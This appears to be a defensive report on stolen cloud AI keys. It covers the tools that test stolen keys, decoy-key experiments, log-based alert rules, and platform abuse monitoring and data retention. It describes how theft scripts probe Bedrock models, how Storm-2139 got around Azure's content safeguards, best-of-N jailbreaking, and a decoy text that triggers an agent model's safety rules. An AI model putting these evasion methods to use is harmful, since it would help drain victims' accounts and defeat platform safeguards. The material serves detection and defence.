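Thieves usually test a stolen cloud key before they use or sell it, because the key may not have permission to call a model. The tests cost almost nothing, but they leave entries in the account owner's logs. An owner who recognises those entries can revoke the key before the expensive calls begin.

### How captured tools test a key

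McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, examined tools that sort stolen AWS keys by their access to Bedrock. McCloskey works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Two of the tools are Python scripts found on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Each script reads a list of keys, tests them and saves the ones that work. One of them goes through these steps:

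1. It calls GetCallerIdentity, an AWS function that returns the account number and the name of the user or role behind a key.
2. In each region (a group of AWS data centres in one part of the world), it calls ListFoundationModels to see which models AWS offers there.
3. It looks for inference profiles, which can route a call to a model in more than one region.
4. It sends the word "ping" to several models and limits each answer to four tokens.
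5. If a model answers, the script can also look up the account's promotional credits.

The script counts any successful answer as proof of access. If a model rejects the request, the script tries once more without the four-token limit, in case the limit caused the error. By default it tests small, cheap models. The answers to 10,000 capped tests would total at most 40,000 tokens and cost less than a dollar at Claude 2's 2024 price. An owner who watches only the bill would never notice them.

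The credits help a thief judge what the account is worth. They could also delay discovery, because the owner would not be charged until the stolen calls had used up the credits.

A separate mode focuses on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to submit a form describing their intended use, and AWS refuses all calls to Claude until they do. When the script detects this refusal, it stops testing Claude in that region and moves on to other companies' models. Its comments mention models as recent as Claude Fable 5, so somebody was keeping it up to date. McCloskey suspects a language model wrote the script because the comments are so wordy.

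Two criminal platforms that Datadog had studied earlier also checked the key's identity, listed the models and then tried several of Anthropic's. They tested them with InvokeModel, whereas the script uses Converse, an AWS function that accepts the same request format for many models. An alert on only one of these functions would miss tools that use the other.

McCloskey also found a platform called KMON_NOC that displays stolen Bedrock credentials in a separate field, with a button to copy them. Datadog had only the code for the platform's web pages, so it could infer the platform's purpose but had not seen it in use. Researchers leak keys on purpose to find out how many people run such tools and how quickly they act, since none of the captured code shows this.

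### Decoy keys and the time to first use

*LLMjacking in the Wild*, by Cabra, describes an experiment in which Entro, a company that sells protection for machine credentials, posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Someone first tried to use a leaked key after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. One visitor asked AWS how much the account was spending. Another made nine requests, apparently from a web browser, to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to call models followed, but Entro had restricted the keys so none could succeed. Cabra does not say how many keys were posted, so the average is only a rough guide.

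Thieves who take a key directly from a server can use it much sooner. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that offered files of AWS credentials to anyone who asked. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it made 19 calls to Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest text model, and AWS refused them all. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also tried credentials ten seconds after taking them.

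The thief disguised these visits as traffic from AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot, and searched for the files where popular AI programs store their keys. The disguise is easy to detect because xAI publishes the addresses its real crawler uses. Over six days the thief collected more than 50 sets of credentials. hrbrmstr could not tell whether the machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool.

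A similar test on longform.social recorded 28 to 48 seconds between a key's theft and its first use. One machine searched 1,139 file locations in 19 seconds. A second machine used the key to make the AWS calls, so blocking only the address that took the file would not have stopped them.

The times are not directly comparable. Entro measured from when its researchers posted a key, so its figure includes the time thieves needed to find the key. On the decoy servers, timing began when the thief took the file. An owner may have several minutes to revoke a key that an employee has just posted on GitHub, but only seconds after a thief copies one from a server.

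Security companies and researchers also look for exposed keys, so the first person to try a leaked key is not always a thief. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes decoy AWS keys on GitHub that set off alerts within minutes, with almost all the attempts coming from one company.

AWS also searches public code for exposed keys, but in one early experiment it warned the key's owner six weeks before it blocked the thief. SC Media reports that the security company Permiso put a decoy key on GitHub on 25 June 2024, and AWS notified Permiso the same day. AWS applied a quarantine policy on 1 August, but that policy did not yet block access to Bedrock. The account lost that access on 6 August.

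Permiso had switched on full logging of prompts and answers. According to its *When AI Gets Hijacked*, Permiso quickly learned from the logs that the thief was running a sexual role-playing service for other people.

Account owners can also use decoys. A hospital could leave a decoy key in a private code repository, where no employee or program has any reason to use it, so any attempt would be strong evidence of an intruder. Other kinds of secret also work. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists server passwords and references to private code among the decoys that Moore planted with AI providers.

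Tracebit, which supplied hrbrmstr's decoy credentials, also sells a version designed to stop AI agents. It contains a short text that triggers the safety rules of the model controlling the agent. Tracebit's *New features context bomb canaries* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of a test account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. This is the seller's own result, and the text may do little against a model with weaker safety rules.

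### What the logs record by default

A decoy key catches a thief only if the thief tries to use it, so owners need the cloud company's logs to notice that a key in daily use has been stolen. AWS and Microsoft automatically record changes to an account, such as the creation of a new machine. More detailed records are often optional, partly because they cost money to store and may contain confidential text.

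| Service | Recorded by default | Must be switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Who called which model, when and from what address; who listed the models or changed settings | Text of prompts and answers |
| SageMaker endpoints | Who created or deleted an endpoint; the total number of calls | Contents of calls |
| SageMaker notebooks and training jobs | Who created them and on what type of machine | Most details of what the code does |
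| Azure's model services | Who deployed a model or retrieved a key; the total number of calls | Records of individual calls |
| Azure Machine Learning | Who created workspaces and machines | Records of individual jobs |

A SageMaker endpoint is the address where a customer's own model receives requests. CloudTrail does not record ordinary calls to an endpoint by default, so the hospital might see the total rise but be unable to tell which key was used. Azure has a similar gap until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", which sends records of individual calls to storage or a monitoring tool.

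CloudTrail keeps 90 days of history by default. An owner who discovers a theft more than 90 days after it began will have lost the earliest entries unless they stored them elsewhere. Cloud companies also change their defaults, so the safest way to check whether calls are logged is to make a harmless one and look for it in the log.

### Which entries deserve an alert

No single entry proves theft, because each has an innocent explanation.

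| Entry in the log | Why a thief might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First call to a new model or region | The thief is testing what the key can reach | A developer is trying a new model |
| Somebody checks or switches off the invocation log | The thief wants to know whether anyone records the prompts | An auditor is checking the same setting |
| New access key or administrator | The intruder wants to keep access after the owner revokes the first key | Staff are replacing an old key |
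| Request for a higher quota | The thief wants more capacity to resell | A new service is about to launch |
| Unexpected GPU machines | The intruder is mining cryptocurrency or training a model | Researchers have started a training run |
| A burst of refused calls | A tool is trying models the key cannot use | An update has broken a program's permissions |

Refused calls are especially useful for detecting misuse because the thief has not yet spent anything. Each refusal in hrbrmstr's records listed the role, the action, the model and the policy that blocked the call. A hospital that has approved only one model could investigate any refused call to another model.

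The identity check is a weaker clue because many legitimate programs make the same call. It worked even on a decoy role whose policy denied everything, so thieves can rely on it, but Entro did not see it. Cabra suggests that thieves avoid it because defenders watch for it, although the thieves may have used different tools.

Alerts on new keys and administrators matter most when an intruder moves quickly. In the case where the intruder used 19 AWS identities, it took eight minutes to get from leaked credentials to full administrator rights, according to Nuth. If the owner had revoked only the original key after ten minutes, the intruder could have continued with the spare administrator account.

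### A published rule and the thieves it would miss

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* automatically raises an alert when a key is used in the same way as in the captured tools. The rule searches CloudTrail for a long-term key that calls ListFoundationModels and then calls a model within 15 minutes. Long-term keys start with AKIA, while temporary ones do not. A production application rarely needs to list the available models just before calling one, because its developers have already chosen which to use.

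The decoy experiments show how much the rule depends on a thief's exact method.

| Thief | What the log would show | Would the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|
| User of the script that McCloskey analysed | ListFoundationModels, then Converse | Yes, if the key is long-term |
| Browser user in Entro's experiment | GetFoundationModelAvailability, then perhaps a model call | No, because the thief used a different function to find models |
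| Thief on hrbrmstr's servers | Converse within ten seconds | No, because the credentials were temporary and the thief did not list models first |

The hospital could extend the rule to temporary credentials and to other functions that reveal which models are available. It could also add an alert for the first call to any new model, which would catch a thief who doesn't list the models first. Each addition would cause more false alarms, especially in an account where developers often experiment.

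### An alert on calls and an alert on the bill

An alert on call volume does not depend on how the thief tested the key. To see what such an alert could save, suppose a thief uses the hospital's key to make 500,000 calls in eight hours, about the rate in the Jet Night incident. Suppose also that the calls cost $1 million, the highest total Muncaster reports from Google's cases.

- Calls: 500,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds = about 17 a second
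- Cost: $1,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds = about $35 a second, or $2 a call

The hospital's own programs make at most 600 calls in any five minutes, so the hospital sets an alert at three times that, 1,800 calls. The thief makes about 5,200 calls in five minutes and passes the limit in less than two. Bedrock sends call totals to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, but the totals take time to arrive and the alert can't go off until the five minutes end. A cautious estimate is ten minutes from the first stolen call to the alert.

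A billing alert takes longer because AWS first has to process the charges. AWS updates the data behind its budget alerts only a few times a day, so the example assumes an eight-hour delay. The last column of the table uses a lower spending rate of $100,000 a day, which some of Google's cases exceeded.

| Response | Time until the key stops working | Loss at $35 a second | Loss at $100,000 a day |
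|---|---|---|---|
| Call alert disables the key automatically | 10 minutes | $21,000 | $700 |
| Call alert goes to a person, who takes another hour | 70 minutes | $146,000 | $4,900 |
| Billing alert disables the key automatically | 8 hours | $1,000,000 | $33,000 |

The call alert saves most of the money in each case, but an hour's delay in responding costs six times as much as the delay in detecting the theft. An alert sent at night to a mailbox nobody reads until morning would be little better than the billing alert.

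The number of calls also doesn't measure how much each one costs. At night, when the hospital's programs are idle, a thief could make five calls a second without reaching the limit, which at $2 a call would cost $36,000 an hour. The hospital can set a lower limit for the night and a second alert on the number of tokens, which follows the cost more closely.

A thief might also imitate the owner's normal use, or spread the calls across many stolen accounts. Either tactic makes the theft harder to detect but limits how much the thief can take from any one account.

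### False alarms from legitimate use

Legitimate work can set off the same alert. If the hospital summarises 100,000 old notes in four hours, it makes about 2,100 calls every five minutes and exceeds its limit of 1,800. The job would use the hospital's usual model and run under a known role from a known address, which would help to distinguish it from a theft. The hospital could raise the limit for that role while the job runs and leave the limits on its other keys unchanged.

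Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms, because it checks the logs so often. A year contains 105,120 five-minute periods. If the rule raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them, that adds up to about 105 false alarms a year. If the hospital has one theft that year and the rule catches it, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

Staff who receive two false alarms a week may start to ignore them, but automatically disabling the wrong key would stop the hospital's own summaries. The hospital could send ordinary alerts to its staff and disable a key automatically only if a second sign appears at the same time, such as an unfamiliar address or a model the hospital has never used. Requiring both signs would delay or prevent the response to a thief who shows only one.

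### GuardDuty and Defender for Cloud

AWS and Microsoft sell services that look for suspicious activity without requiring customers to write every rule. Amazon GuardDuty analyses CloudTrail records, learns which actions each identity normally takes and reports unusual ones. It also looks for specific signs of theft, such as credentials issued to a cloud machine being used from outside AWS.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud's plan for AI services checks for suspicious access and unusual volumes of use. It also analyses prompts for attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

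Customers have to enable these services and pay for them. The decoy experiments provide little evidence of the services' accuracy. Cabra, for example, does not report whether GuardDuty detected the people who tried Entro's keys. A hospital can run a small test by using a restricted key from an unfamiliar network to call a model it has never used, and timing the alert. One test would not provide a detection rate, but it would show whether the alert works and reaches someone who can act on it.

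### Limits that do not depend on an alert

A leaked key is harmless if it expires before anyone finds it, but many keys remain valid for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public code repositories. All 543,699 credentials, which cover many services besides AI, still worked in July 2026. Half had been public for at least 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

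GitHub tries to block credentials before they reach public code. Truffle Security found that this roughly halves the rate at which credentials of the types GitHub recognises get through, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of types it does not recognise. Owners therefore cannot rely on GitHub to stop an employee from publishing a credential by mistake.

Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports Sysdig's advice to replace long-lived keys with IAM roles, which provide temporary access. This would make most old leaks useless, but it would not stop a thief who uses a credential ten seconds after taking it. At $35 a second, a credential that lasts one hour could still cost the hospital about $125,000.

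A cap on tokens per minute takes effect immediately, because the platform refuses any calls above it. In Sysdig's 2024 estimate, lowering AWS's cap from 500,000 tokens a minute to 100,000 would have cut the daily loss in each region from $11,520 to $2,304. Azure customers can set a cap for each model they deploy. AWS customers can enforce one in a gateway, provided thieves cannot bypass the gateway and call Bedrock directly. A thief who uses up the cap would also block the hospital's own calls, because a cap reserves no capacity for the owner.

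A budget alert that only sends an email does not cap spending. Some budget tools can also remove permissions automatically, but only after the billing data arrives.

The hospital can also block models and regions it does not use. Blocking worked on hrbrmstr's decoy role, where a single policy denied everything and every attempt to call a model failed. A working account cannot deny everything, but a hospital that uses one model in one region can block every other model and region. It can also block Bedrock completely in accounts that do not need it.

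The hospital should set these restrictions at the organisation level, because an intruder who gained administrator rights in an individual account could remove any restrictions set there. The same kind of policy can forbid large GPU machines in accounts that do not train models.

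## What platform operators detect and how well

The hospital's alerts cover only its own account, but the platform operator sees every customer's traffic, so it can notice one program testing hundreds of stolen keys or the same forbidden request arriving from many accounts. The operator also has to find paying customers who misuse a model with their own keys, because nothing has been stolen and no other customer has a reason to complain.

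### How Microsoft screens Azure's OpenAI models

Microsoft runs a content filter on each request as it arrives and uses abuse monitoring to look for patterns across a customer's requests.

Microsoft's filter uses classifiers, models that sort text or images into categories, to rate each prompt and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high severity. The filter can block a harmful answer before the customer receives it. Microsoft says it does not store prompts or answers for filtering.

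Abuse monitoring combines the filter's ratings over time. According to Microsoft, the system scores a customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) raise the score. Using several signals should help keep a hospital from being mistaken for an abuser when its notes describe assaults and suicide attempts. Microsoft's scale counts medical uses of such language as safe, and even if a classifier misjudges some notes, the hospital is unlikely to attempt jailbreaks.

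If the score is high enough, the system may pick a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. A language model normally does the review and does not store the text. Microsoft employees step in when the automated review is not confident enough or is unavailable. They need a manager's approval for temporary access, and they look up individual requests by number. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

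It is unclear how long Microsoft keeps the text it stores for human review. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's forum, points out that the documentation used to say up to 30 days but that the sentence was no longer there. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's privacy page doesn't give a period either, though it does say that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI.

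Customers with very confidential data can apply for modified monitoring, which ends the storage and the human review. Microsoft offers this only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, so a small clinic would probably not qualify. Automated review can continue, but Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers. An approved customer can check that storage is off by looking up a setting called "ContentLogging", though this relies on Microsoft's own report about its system.

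### Longer retention on Bedrock

In April 2026, AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated. Classifiers examined prompts and answers, nobody read them, and Bedrock did not store them. By November, AWS had introduced 30-day storage for the Claude Fable 5 family and some other models. AWS's abuse detection page limits human review of the stored Fable traffic to what a classifier has flagged, but its data retention page allows staff to review any request to these models.

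Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform from 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Retaining the prompts allows a detection system to connect these attempts, nearly all of which fail, instead of checking each one in isolation.

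Some Bedrock models require customers to switch on a review setting before calling them. Bedrock refuses the call if the account is set to zero data retention. A thief with the hospital's key therefore could not use Claude Fable unless the hospital had already accepted retention or the key had permission to change the setting. No text is kept from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the setting.

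Some large customers, those eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, keep zero data retention on the Fable models until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them hold the retained text in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

### Google's three levels

Google Cloud applies different rules to three groups of models on its platform, formerly called Vertex AI. For most of its own models, Google runs classifiers on customers' prompts. If the classifiers find something suspicious, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may then read them. Customers who have negotiated a Master Agreement with Google Cloud are exempt from this storage by default.

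Google may log prompts and answers for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) even if no classifier has flagged anything. It logs all prompts and answers for the models it designates as "Advanced AI", including Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. The table compares these rules with those of the other two platforms.

| Platform and models | What the operator keeps | For how long | Who may read it | Main exemption |
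|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI models | Text selected for human review | No published period | Microsoft staff | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks | Eligible customers, on request |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS staff | Customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme |
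| Google, most of its own models | Prompts, after a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google staff | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
| Google, "Advanced AI" models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google staff | Projects that the model's developer approves |

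Even within one company, data retention rules depend on which service the customer uses. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days on its separate Gemini API for developers.

The platforms also differ in what they share with a model's developer. AWS says it passes no Bedrock content to model developers. Google says customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must allow Google to share the retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says this data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data there, though neither company says this explicitly.

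Most of the exemptions go to large customers with negotiated contracts. These customers are easier to identify and hold responsible, so the policy makes some sense for deliberate misuse by the customer. It works less well against theft, because someone who steals a key from an exempt company also gets the exemption, and the operator has less evidence of what the thief did.

### Models that customers deploy themselves

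Operators promise much less screening when customers run their own models on rented machines. For Amazon SageMaker, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes screening for models that customers build from Amazon's Nova. Classifiers automatically check these models' prompts and answers, and AWS does not store the text or have staff read it. The page describes no such screening for open models that customers download and deploy.

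Azure Machine Learning offers managed compute and serverless deployments. With managed compute, the model runs on virtual machines dedicated to one customer, who is responsible for managing them (Microsoft, *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*). A customer who wants a content filter has to send the text to Microsoft's Content Safety service (Microsoft, *Model catalog and collections in Azure AI Foundry portal*). With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the machines and turns a filter on by default. Customers can turn the filter off for an individual endpoint, and it does not apply if they call the model through certain other interfaces (Microsoft, *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*).

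An intruder who hijacks an account with permission to rent GPUs could install an open model and avoid the screening that Bedrock or Azure's OpenAI service would apply. The operator could still see a sudden order for expensive machines, the addresses those machines contact, and the bill. It might detect the theft from these records, but it would have little evidence of whether the intruder was writing fraudulent emails or running a harmless chatbot.

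### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using stolen keys on Azure's OpenAI service, TechTarget reports. Microsoft later sued the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected keys that customers had exposed publicly and resold access to the models, with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

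Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program called de3u that let people send requests to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The defendants also ran versions of OAI Reverse Proxy, the key-sharing program from Sysdig's first LLMjacking case. Requests reached Azure through a computer at an AWS address in Virginia, and the group's software copied the finished images back to it. Such a relay hides individual users from the operator, but it can also help the operator detect misuse, because keys belonging to unrelated customers are used from the same address.

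Azure already had content filters, lists of blocked words and a feature that rewrote image prompts to make them safer. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that the defendants got around its safeguards and made "thousands of harmful images". Content screening can also miss misuse when nobody circumvents it. Of the seven users listed in the complaint, three had gained access illegally but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. A content filter would have had no reason to flag them, because only the stolen key made their use improper.

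Microsoft traced some of the group through a lawsuit it filed in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a federal judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. After the court papers became public in January, members of the group discussed the case and guessed at one another's identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, apparently members themselves, emailed the lawyers to blame their associates. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, although a tip from someone with a grudge is weak evidence for the number.

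On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

All of this is one party's account in a civil case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, states that the seizures cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrest or judgment. The same list reports prison sentences for members of a phishing business that Microsoft disrupted a month earlier. The public record therefore supports the claim that Microsoft took down one reseller's infrastructure, but does not show that the market shrank. Google described the same trade in November 2026, with much higher costs to the victims.

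### Accounts that copy a model

A company can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights by sending it a very large number of prompts and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A request to solve an equation looks the same whether it comes from a student or a rival laboratory, so a classifier that checks one prompt at a time has little evidence of distillation to go on. To detect it, the operator has to work out which accounts are part of the same effort.

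In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would not stand out for a business customer. Anthropic said it had connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronized traffic. Each signal has innocent explanations. For instance, a university's staff may share a network address, and a reseller may pay for many clients with one card. Several signals together are more convincing, but Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records.

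Similar wording can also connect accounts. Google says it may turn logged text for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) into "anonymized shingles" to analyse patterns of use. Shingles are short, overlapping pieces of a text. Suppose two accounts send these prompts:

- Summarise this patient note for the ward
- Summarise this patient note for the clinic

Each prompt contains five shingles of three words. The two prompts share four of their six distinct shingles, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Two unrelated prompts would usually share none. A program that compares shingles can find thousands of prompts made from one template without anyone reading them. Google does not publish the length of its shingles or the similarity that would make it investigate. The only purpose it gives for the shingles is safe use and compliance with its agreements.

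A copier could respond by rewording each prompt or by dividing the work among several platforms. Because AWS does not share Bedrock's prompts with developers, Anthropic could not compare them with the prompts it receives directly. Each company might see only a few unremarkable accounts, even if their combined records would reveal a campaign.

Criminals' use of AI agents also makes it more important for platform operators to look for links between requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several cooperating agents. An attack divided among agents may reach the model as many small programming questions, few of which look dangerous alone.

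### What operators have measured

Reports of disrupted groups and banned accounts show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how often, because operators cannot report misuse they failed to notice. Judging how well a system works would require knowing the share of misused accounts it catches and the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags. Microsoft, AWS and Google describe their monitoring at length in their documentation but give neither figure.

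Measuring the first figure requires misuse that the tester already knows about. In 2025, Anthropic published such a test of classifiers designed to stop people from getting help with weapons such as chemical and biological agents. It sent 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts to a version of Claude. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

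This result is good evidence that a classifier can block a known type of request without refusing many legitimate ones. It is much weaker evidence about detecting hijacked accounts, because the test judged single prompts and a thief's prompts may be harmless. The result also depends on how closely Anthropic's generated prompts resemble those of a determined attacker.

An operator could test its account monitoring in a similar way by giving outside testers 100 accounts, having them imitate key thieves at unannounced times, and recording how many accounts the monitoring team found and how long it took. Dragos's planted secrets used the same principle. The test would overstate how well the team detects real thieves if they were more careful than the testers.

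### False alarms among a million accounts

The operator faces the same problem of false alarms as the hospital, but across far more accounts. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and thieves have hijacked 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Hijacked accounts flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000
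- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 1,095 = 8.7%

More than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only one innocent account in a thousand, because innocent accounts far outnumber hijacked ones. If thieves had hijacked 1,000 accounts, about 49% of the same detector's flags would be correct. To judge how far to trust its flags, an operator therefore needs to know both the detector's error rates and how common hijacking is, which nobody has established publicly.

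Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on what the operator does with the flags. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each, reviewing all 1,095 takes about 550 hours, which a large cloud company has the staff to do. Automatically suspending every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 legitimate customers.

A second signal can reduce the false alarms. Suppose the first detector flags a jump in the number of calls, and the second flags an address that is also using other customers' keys. Suppose also that the second signal appears in 80% of hijacked accounts and 2% of innocent ones. The table shows the results if the operator requires both signals or acts on either.

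| Rule | Hijacked accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Both signals, with unrelated errors | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| Both signals, with related errors | 76 | 300 | 20% |
| Either signal, with unrelated errors | 99 | 21,000 | 0.5% |

Requiring both signals removes almost all the false alarms, but the operator misses 24 hijacked accounts instead of 5. The improvement also depends on the two signals producing false alarms for different reasons. If 30% of the innocent accounts with a jump in calls also show the second signal, as in the third row, the share of correct flags falls from 79% to 20%. Such an overlap could occur if many of these accounts had just moved their software to the same commercial gateway, which would increase their traffic and send it all from one address.

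Like the hospital, the operator could immediately block only the keys that show both signals and send the remaining accounts to reviewers. If the two signals' errors are unrelated, this would block 76 stolen keys and 20 legitimate ones. Reviewers would then check about 1,000 accounts, 19 of them hijacked. If they wrote to the owners, the response could still be slow, because AWS emails its questions about suspected abuse to the account's address, where they may sit unread.

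## Whether an operator can detect misuse it cannot read

An enclave that hides the hospital's notes from the platform operator also hides the prompts of someone who stole the hospital's key, so the operator's filters and reviewers cannot read them. *FuseFSS* (2026), which makes a form of secure multiparty computation more efficient, acknowledges that private access to powerful models "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention".

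An enclave hides the text from the operator but not from the program inside it. The model has to process the prompt to answer it, and a misuse classifier in the same enclave could process it too. The open questions are what may leave the enclave, how long anyone may keep it and who decides.

Few customers of the large platforms face these questions yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that neither Bedrock nor Google's platform offered enclave protection for calls to ready-made models. The disputes of 2026 mostly concerned prompts that providers stored in readable form.

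### The cases for privacy and oversight

Companies want to keep trade secrets from a provider that might learn from them, and many also have legal duties to control who sees their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that regulated companies must control who sees privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. The payments company Stripe wants its conversation logs to stay in its own AWS account.

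Courts can also demand stored text, and a provider that keeps no chats has none to hand over. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times's copyright suit.

Anthropic argues for oversight, saying it has seen attempts at fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks, some using credentials stolen from business customers. It wants to keep the text for a time to connect attacks spread over many sessions and accounts. Its monitoring also looks for attempts to develop biological weapons.

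OpenAI agrees that some dangers become visible only across several exchanges. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples such as people who probe the safeguards repeatedly or disguise a threat as routine research. OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who should hold the evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's view that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

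Anthropic's argument is stronger for cyberattacks split into innocent-looking pieces than for stolen keys, because a sudden surge in calls can reveal a stolen key without anyone reading a prompt.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's retention rule took effect in June 2026 and overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. According to JetStream's *AI Advisory*, only a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged data, and their tools block downloads and record every access.

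On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms had begun to demand new guarantees, or to reduce or stop their use of the models. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) put it more cautiously, writing that they "could restrict or cease" use. The details come from 华尔街见闻's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, a Chinese site's repost of a blogger's account:

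- Nvidia kept Claude Fable for less sensitive work and moved its supply-chain monitoring to its own Nemotron models.
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, would not offer Fable to its customers until Anthropic made an irrevocable promise of zero retention.
- The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred staff from using the commercial version of Fable in the security software it delivers to clients.

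The accounts conflict on Palantir. 钛媒体's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型* reports that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to make the promise. These are all press reports rather than statements by the three firms. Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour its own models and to sell confidential GPUs.

The Information describes the firms' motive as "paranoia" over whether Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from customers' intellectual property. That fear is not evidence that either company trained on a business customer's secrets. 华尔街见闻 adds that firms became uneasy after Anthropic described scanning about 481 million interaction records in a safety assessment. Anthropic had meant to show how well it could detect misuse, but customers also learned how much it could examine.

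华尔街见闻 also mentions a New York University mathematician who accused OpenAI of training on personal conversations without permission to solve mathematical problems, but it offers no evidence for the accusation. OpenAI says it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.

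### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both companies have responded with systems that let the customer keep the text while the provider's software looks for misuse. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in early September, the customer can hold the logs and the encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. These systems send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

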